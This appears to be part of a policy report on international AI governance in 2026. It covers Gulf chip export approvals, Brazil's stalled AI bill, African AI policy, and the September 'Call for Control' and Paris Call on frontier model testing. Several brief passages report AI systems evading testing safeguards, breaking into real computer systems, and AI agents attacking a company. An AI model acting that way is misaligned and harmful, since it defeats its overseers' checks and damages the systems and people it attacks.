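| UAE | Data protection law; rules on autonomous systems in Dubai's financial free zone | AI charter (2024) |
| Saudi Arabia | Personal Data Protection Law | AI ethics principles (2023); draft Global AI Hub Law (2025) |
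| Brazil | General data protection law; electoral court's rules on AI in campaigns | Bill 2338/2023, which only the Senate has passed |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act (2019) | National AI strategy for 2025–2030 |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act (2013) | AI policy framework (2024); draft AI policy, withdrawn in 2026 |

### What the Gulf states give for chips

The United States used to block large chip sales to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China. That changed in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the US and the UAE announced a campus of AI data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, would build the campus and run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

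The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to buyers Washington hasn't approved. It also agreed to check more closely who rents the computing power, which the two governments reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States across all industries.

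In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 35,000 of them could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in less than four weeks. Either company would have enough hardware to train a frontier model, but would still need researchers and data.

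The UAE has since moved ahead of Saudi Arabia. A rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), placed it among America's closest export-control partners on 10 July. But exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips there unless every user is on an approved list of Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies' approval doesn't extend to their contractors or to state-owned companies.

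Saudi Arabia has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), attributes the difference partly to the UAE's closer defence ties with the United States. An American export-control officer also works with the authorities in the UAE, which makes it easier for Washington to judge their compliance. The two countries don't clearly differ in their links to China. G42 gave up its Huawei ties, but other Emirati funds still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

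Approvals have become much larger since 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department cleared 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, as The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reported. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and the rest are for QAI, the state's AI company.

### What has been built

An approval limits how many chips a company may buy but doesn't show how many have arrived. Humain had Nvidia and AMD systems running for customers in Saudi Arabia by about September 2026, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). It plans up to 500 megawatts with Nvidia over five years. In October the two companies expanded their deal by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

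G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre, on the campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and others. The first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. This first phase is 4 per cent of the capacity the two governments announced in 2025.

The rest may be spread across several sites. In March, during the American war with Iran, attacks damaged two Amazon data-centre zones in the UAE. Amazon said in September that it could not restore resources and data that customers had stored in only one zone there. The UAE now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single campus, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Electricity is another limit. At full capacity, the project could use power equal to a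 quarter of the UAE's current demand, Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free status on 6 April 2027 unless BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, decides otherwise. Under the July rule, they have to apply for renewed approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. BIS hasn't explained whether becoming a U.S. company means registering in an American state, moving headquarters or selling a majority stake.

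Export-control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). It may let the US government back out if technology leaks to China, or give it leverage in negotiations over investment. The administration has taken stakes in strategically important companies such as Intel, and may want one in G42.

Becoming an American company would damage part of G42's business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", computing power that they can use under their own laws. American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data from US companies wherever the companies store it, so customers would have less reason to believe that promise. The UAE has some influence over the outcome, because Microsoft is an investor in G42 and Emirati money has gone into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

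Political support in Washington for these deals has weakened. According to Lau and colleagues, reports in November about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China, strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter export controls. Before the midterms, Democrats said they would investigate whether an Emirati purchase of 49 per cent of the Trump family's crypto company influenced chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute still doubts that Washington will reverse course, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

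A rule in force since 19 November already limits how Gulf data centres can use their chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. G42's place on the approved list wouldn't exempt it, because the July rule left such end-use controls in force.

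### Gulf rules on AI, and the UAE's support for testing

Both countries' domestic AI rules are much lighter than the conditions on their chips. The UAE's 2024 charter sets out 12 principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but no penalties. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial law, has had a binding regulation since 2023. It requires companies there to tell people when an autonomous system processes their personal data, and imposes further duties if the processing is high-risk.

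Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published ethics principles in 2023 that sort systems by risk, but companies adopt them voluntarily. In April 2025 the telecoms regulator consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under foreign law. The draft is meant to attract customers by settling whose law protects their data, and it doesn't address whether a model is dangerous.

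The UAE nevertheless joined the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, the same month Trump rejected global rules on AI. Joining the call didn't break its agreements with Washington, because the July rule restricts who may receive the chips and doesn't cover how the UAE regulates models.

Mandatory tests would also place little burden on Emirati developers at first. Falcon 180B, released by an Abu Dhabi institute in 2023, had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below even the EU's threshold. American and Chinese developers would do most of the testing, and a country that hosts other companies' models in its data centres benefits if somebody has tested them. Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the UAE has invested, have called for stronger oversight.

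Signing a non-binding call is much easier than passing a law. If the UAE required OpenAI to pass a government test before running a new model in Abu Dhabi, it would burden one of the companies its data centres depend on. The requirement would also come shortly before G42 needs a decision from the Commerce Secretary, who has to consult the State Department and the president's national security adviser. The UAE has not yet had to weigh its support for testing against these interests.

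### What Brazil's Senate passed

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, had introduced it the year before, using a draft by a commission of legal experts. The bill isn't law, because the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, hasn't voted on it.

The Senate's text follows the AI Act in sorting AI systems by risk. It would ban uses with "excessive risk", such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. High-risk uses, which include hiring, education, medical diagnosis and the courts, would require an assessment of their effects on people's rights. Companies could be fined up to R$50 million per violation, around $9 million at 2025 exchange rates.

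People would have rights against the companies. Anyone would be entitled to know when they were dealing with an AI system. If a high-risk system rejected someone's job application, they could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020, already gives people some rights over automated decisions, so the senators weren't only copying Europe.

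They did take the term "systemic risk" from the EU. Developers of general-purpose models that pose such risk would have to test them before release and document any dangers they couldn't remove. But the bill has no compute threshold, and it describes systemic risk in terms of significant harm to fundamental rights. The hypothetical company used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train its larger model, but it could not tell from that figure whether the stricter duties applied. It would have to wait for the regulator's criteria.

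Brazil's Senate went further on copyright than the EU, which lets rights holders opt out of data mining but doesn't make developers pay those who don't opt out. Under Article 65 of the bill, developers would have to pay for protected works they use to train AI, and would negotiate the payment individually or collectively. They would also have to publish a summary of those works. Universities, museums and libraries could mine data for non-commercial purposes without paying, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

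### What the senators removed

Shortly before the vote, the senators took algorithms that recommend and distribute social media content off the high-risk list. Opposition members had objected that regulating them could lead to censorship, and large platforms clearly stood to benefit from the change. The senators also made companies' preliminary risk assessments optional, except for generative and general-purpose AI. This was a concession to industry, which had complained about the cost of assessing every ordinary product.

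The exception keeps the duty for the models most likely to pose severe risks. Removing recommendation systems is harder to justify by cost, since the largest platforms can easily afford an assessment. Musicians, writers and publishers had more success than critics of the platforms, because the payment rules stayed in.

### Why Brazil's bill has stalled

The Chamber received the bill in March 2025 and sent it to a special committee. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote, saying that deputies were still drafting their version and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) reported that the vote had then been delayed until after the October elections. On 5 November the committee was still waiting for an opinion from Aguinaldo Ribeiro,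 the deputy in charge of the bill, and neither the committee nor the full Chamber had scheduled a vote.

Any change by the deputies would send the bill back to the Senate, which is why Motta wanted an agreement first. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication. If Brazil published it in March 2027, companies would have until early 2029 to comply, though the copyright rules would start sooner. Meanwhile, Brazil's electoral court has imposed its own rules on AI in campaigns, including a ban on deepfakes.

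American trade pressure has coincided with much of this delay. In July 2025 Trump announced 50 per cent tariffs on Brazilian goods. His letter to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was mainly about the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, Lula's predecessor, but also accused Brazil of attacking American companies' digital trade. That month the US Trade Representative opened an investigation that covered digital trade. Deputies had reason to expect trouble with the United States over a law that would make American developers pay for training data.

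But there is little evidence that the tariffs stopped the bill. Trump's letter didn't mention it, and Motta's public explanation was the lack of agreement with the Senate. The Chamber has also shown that it is willing to regulate American technology companies. On 3 December 2026 it passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets by 311 votes to 160, according to *Câmara aprova projeto para regular concorrência em mercados digitais* (2026). That bill now goes to the Senate. It would let Brazil's competition authority impose special duties on the largest platforms.

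Brazilian business helped that bill pass. The banks' federation supported it, and the national industry confederation, which had fought parts of the AI bill, contributed to the text. Companies that buy services from the big platforms would gain from stronger competition, and the finance ministry estimated savings of up to R$50.6 billion. The AI bill would impose duties on many of the same companies. Opposition from domestic business seems to explain the different results better than American pressure, which threatened both bills.

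Brazil's access to chips has also become less secure. The American rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries because of the risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian rival would need. BIS did not connect the requirement to Brazil's AI bill, but the rule will make it harder for Brazilian companies to reduce their dependence on American ones.

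### Kenya and South Africa

Kenya's national AI strategy, launched in March 2025, sets priorities until 2030 for digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, and calls for a governance system to support them. It guides ministries but doesn't oblige developers to test models or report accidents.

Kenya's Data Protection Act does have penalties, and the authorities have used it against a foreign company, Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded. Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency in return for iris scans. The government suspended the project in 2023, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the data deleted because Worldcoin hadn't properly assessed the risks to privacy or obtained valid consent. Kenya could act because Worldcoin had people and equipment in the country, and it would have much less power over a laboratory that trained a dangerous model in California.

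South Africa's communications department published an AI policy framework in August 2024 and a full draft policy in April 2026. The draft proposed new institutions, including an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. Within weeks, journalists found that some academic articles in its reference list didn't exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

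A new draft has to go through cabinet and public consultation before it can become policy, and Parliament would have to pass a law to create a regulator with power over developers. Until then, South Africans rely on older laws such as the Protection of Personal Information Act, which restricts companies' use of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. The Act could help someone refused a loan by an algorithm, but it doesn't address whether the underlying model could carry out a cyberattack.

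### The African Union's strategy and the limits on carrying it out

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages the 55 member states to write national strategies, train people, invest in data and computing, and reduce risks to human rights and African cultures. The Union can coordinate this work but, unlike the European Commission, it cannot fine developers. Each state decides whether to turn the strategy into law.

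Computing power is the most visible shortage. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa and another 9,000 in four other countries, including Kenya. If the first 3,000 were as fast as H100s and ran at half their peak speed, they would take about 78 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than two years to reach 10²⁶. This assumes they would do nothing else in that time, although they are meant to serve hospitals, universities and start-ups.

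Electricity would limit larger projects even if African countries could get the chips. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power, starting with 100 megawatts and eventually reaching a gigawatt. At full size it would need power equal to more than two-fifths of Kenya's peak demand, which was about 2.3 gigawatts in early 2025.

At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments and companies proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. A fund that large depends heavily on investors from outside Africa, who are more likely to pay for data centres that could earn them money than for public officials to inspect them.

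Yet the shortage of inspectors may be harder to fix. Even the EU's AI Office is short of evaluators, and few African regulators could hire more than a handful of people with the same skills. Kenya has partly addressed this by joining the international network of AI safety institutes as a founding member in November 2024, which lets its officials learn from tests they couldn't run alone. African governments could also ask developers for the risk reports they already write for the EU, perhaps as a condition of selling to ministries and state-owned companies. That would cost governments far less than testing each model themselves, although they would still need people who can judge whether the reports are reliable.

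## Joint calls for international oversight and who signed them

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries called for mandatory tests of frontier models and for evaluations that every region could rely on. Finland and Norway had started this initiative, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, which can't test frontier models on their own. Seven weeks later, France, five other governments and ten companies signed a second statement, the Paris Call. Neither text is binding, and the United States and China were not among the first signatories of either.

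### The call of 21 September

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the call on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. They referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. A few days earlier, Støre had explained his concern to a news agency, saying that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

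The full text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders want:

- companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions can get expertise and trusted evaluations;
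- UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, leaving it unclear who would make it mandatory. A company can require its own staff to test every model, as many already do in their safety frameworks, but only a government can penalise a company that doesn't. A government that signed the call has therefore not promised to pass a testing law. The Straits Times pointed out that the leaders also did not ask anyone to slow development.

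Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed up to more independent evaluation than the EU's own statute requires. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't oblige providers to use outside evaluators, although the voluntary Code of Practice does in most cases. Her signature also renewed the EU's push, under way since at least 2019, for rules that other governments would share. A common testing standard would help the AI Office, which has few evaluators, make more use of tests that other countries had already run.

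AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thought the leaders were too hesitant. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argued that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and anti-hacking laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that the Commission doesn't need a treaty to evaluate a model or fine its provider. But Kenya can't use the Commission's powers, and the EU can enforce its own law while it negotiates.

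Støre and Stubb held a virtual follow-up meeting in October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 28 October that the leaders had discussed sharing reports of AI incidents, and that interested countries could begin with a pilot programme. He wants the reports to cover near misses, as in aviation, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. This would go well beyond the American state laws, under which a developer that loses control of a model generally must report this only if someone is hurt.

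### How an international institution might work

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors measure a country's nuclear material and compare the result with what its government has declared. If material is missing, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

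A model's capabilities are harder to measure than uranium. If governments agreed to meet whenever a model could break into a well-defended hospital network without human help, they would first need a test for that ability. They would also have to decide how long the model may reason and which tools it may use, since both affect the result. Someone would then have to run the test before release, and possibly during training, when a model can already do damage.

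If the model crossed the threshold, the governments would meet. Støre and Stubb left open what the governments would do next. Even if the governments had no power to stop the release, an early warning could give hospitals time to repair their systems.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, the testing system and the institution. They would also need access to laboratories that are mostly in the United States and China. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, has called for those two countries to agree to a global pact similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that humans "remain in control" (Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*). His proposal puts the responsibility on the governments that could open the laboratories. But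 India refuses to sign that treaty and might object to an AI pact that resembled it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and asked experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to work with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous, but it doesn't have the staff or legal powers to inspect laboratories.

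### The Paris Call of 9 November

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, many of them by video, on 9 November. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the researcher Yoshua Bengio. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that the French presidency called the resulting declaration the first to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response. Companies had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the declaration is probably new mainly because developers and governments signed the same text.

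The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies among the first signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Hugging Face signed alongside the company whose agents had attacked it in July. Google, Meta and xAI, which had signed the White House accord, were not on the list. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero.

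The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This may be the most useful promise in the text, because developers now choose many of their own tests and outsiders often can't compare the results. Outsiders can also check whether the signatories keep it. But results on hacking or biological weapons are the most likely to count as sensitive, so the repository could have the least information about the most serious risks.

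Another commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little to the existing duties of a company selling in the EU. In the United States, developers still set their own limits on risk, so the commitment will have little effect there until an authority writes the standards.

The commitment covers a model's whole "lifecycle", under the oversight of those authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this wording while some lawyers were arguing that the AI Act doesn't apply to tests before release. Their signatures don't settle that legal question, but either company would look inconsistent if it now told the Commission that its pre-release tests were outside the Commission's authority.

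ABC Color lists further commitments. Developers would publish their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. The signatories would improve early warnings of serious incidents. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm in another country. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

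### Who signed

The table gives the first signatories of both texts. Both remain open to others.

| | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU and its members | European Commission, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | Finland, France, Netherlands |
| Other European countries | Iceland, Moldova, Norway | Norway |
| Other Western countries | Australia, Canada | Canada |
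| Non-Western countries | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
| Companies | None | Ten |

The September list has 22 names but 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. News reports gave different totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. The Independent Singapore reported that nine more countries signed shortly afterwards, so a country missing from the table may have joined since. France led the Paris Call but was not on the Finnish president's list in September.

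Seven of the 20 countries are non-Western. Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the UAE are all in Asia, although The Straits Times described Singapore as the only Asian country involved. Bahrain, Türkiye and the UAE signed through their foreign ministers, and the others through a president or head of government.

Wong said Singapore supported the call because the risks cross borders. Josephine Teo, his digital minister, added that practical work had to back up cooperation, and cited efforts by Singapore's AI Safety Institute to contribute to global safety standards (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*).

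### What the absent governments did instead

Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone took part in Macron's meeting but were not among the first signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that no official EU representative did. That is odd for a discussion of common rules, because the European Commission has more legal power over frontier developers than any government that signed.

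| | September call at launch | Paris Call at signature | Position or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not signed | Took part, not signed | Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN; agreed to a dialogue with China |
| China | Not signed | Not signed | Agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with the United States |
| United Kingdom | Not signed | Took part, not signed | Offers its testing expertise; plans to raise AI in the G20 |
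| Japan | Not signed | Took part, not signed | Wants closer exchange on evaluating risks; says countries can supervise models differently |
| India | Not signed | Not signed | Preparing an AI law; says rules must be "globally aligned" |

Only Trump's position is a clear reason for refusing to sign. The call proposes an international institution close to what he denounced at the UN the next day. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, supported more technical cooperation but stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to supervising models, according to Libnanews. Her position fits Japan's AI law, which has no fines. It may explain why she didn't sign a text about strict compliance, but she didn't present it as an objection to the Paris Call.

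The United States has accepted weaker language elsewhere. CP24 (2026) reported that in May the digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, acknowledged "certain risks" from AI. In 2027 the United States will chair the G7 and the UK will chair the larger G20, which also includes China and India. British officials therefore have a better chance than the Finns or Norwegians of bringing the main absentees together to discuss the subject.

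### British and Canadian policy

Neither the UK nor Canada has a statute for frontier AI. Canada's government proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Both offer testing expertise instead. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, helped test Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release but had no power to delay the launch.

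British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who joined Macron's meeting remotely, offered the institute's expertise to the international effort. He also spoke of AI's benefits, such as treatments for cancer and dementia. The UK had also declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, under a different prime minister. Both times, it took part in the talks and stayed free to set its own rules.

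Canada signed both of the 2026 texts. It launched an AI safety institute in November 2024, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced closer cooperation between this institute and its UK counterpart. Canada and Australia plan to exchange evaluation methods and do joint research on reducing the risks of advanced systems, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers said they would explore working together on frontier models designed for safety from the start. These agreements place no obligations on developers, but work under them could produce the trained people and tests that an international institution would need.

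### Canada's proposed technology stability board

Canada has also proposed a technology stability board. The obvious comparison is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the United States, China and other countries.

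The FSB's members look for weaknesses in the financial system, recommend standards and review how well each country has applied them. The board can't fine a bank or overrule a government. In 2015, for example, it set a standard for how much the largest banks should be able to lose in a crisis without needing public money, but the standard didn't bind any bank until national authorities put it into their own rules.

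A technology board modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) could recommend tests for dangerous capabilities, collect incident reports and publish reviews of how each government supervises its developers. Governments that object to international inspectors might accept a board that only makes recommendations. Trump might still refuse, but American officials are at least familiar with the model because the United States already belongs to the FSB.

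When the FSB began work, its members already had regulators who licensed banks, inspected their accounts and could order them to change, but few governments have anything similar for frontier AI. If a technology board recommended that developers test every model for hacking ability, the Commission could take the recommendation into account when enforcing the AI Act. The British and Canadian governments have no frontier AI statute that would let them require the tests, so they would have to pass a law first or ask developers to agree.

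The board was still a proposal in early December 2026, and neither call creates it. However, the Paris signatories promised to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation, which could give Canada a chance to advance the proposal.

### What a signature shows

Signing the September call is a poor guide to a country's own laws. Kenya and the UAE were among the first signatories, although neither requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce their risks. South Korea has that requirement but wasn't among the first to sign. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that Norway, which helped to launch the call, was still working on its own AI safety strategy three weeks later. Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, where the AI Act makes developers evaluate their most capable models, but those governments had accepted that duty long before September.

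A missing signature also does not show that a government opposes cooperation. China and India both signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. A year later, China, India and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Those texts were mainly about access to AI and contained no demand for mandatory testing. Governments seem to sign or refuse according to what each text asks for, so a country's signature count is a poor measure of its support for regulation.

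Signing the September call had a small diplomatic drawback, because signatories publicly backed the kind of institution the US president opposes. The UAE signed even though it depends on American chips. Critics at home can also quote the call against governments that signed it. Albanese's government is developing legislation on AI risks, and if the bill leaves out testing before release, Australian members of parliament can ask why he called for it in New York.

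Governments would provide stronger evidence by funding evaluators, making testing compulsory by law, or joining Wong's pilot programme. They could also refuse to buy models that no independent body has tested, and even countries without a frontier laboratory can do this. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the simplest check will be whether their test results appear in the public repository in a form that outsiders can compare.
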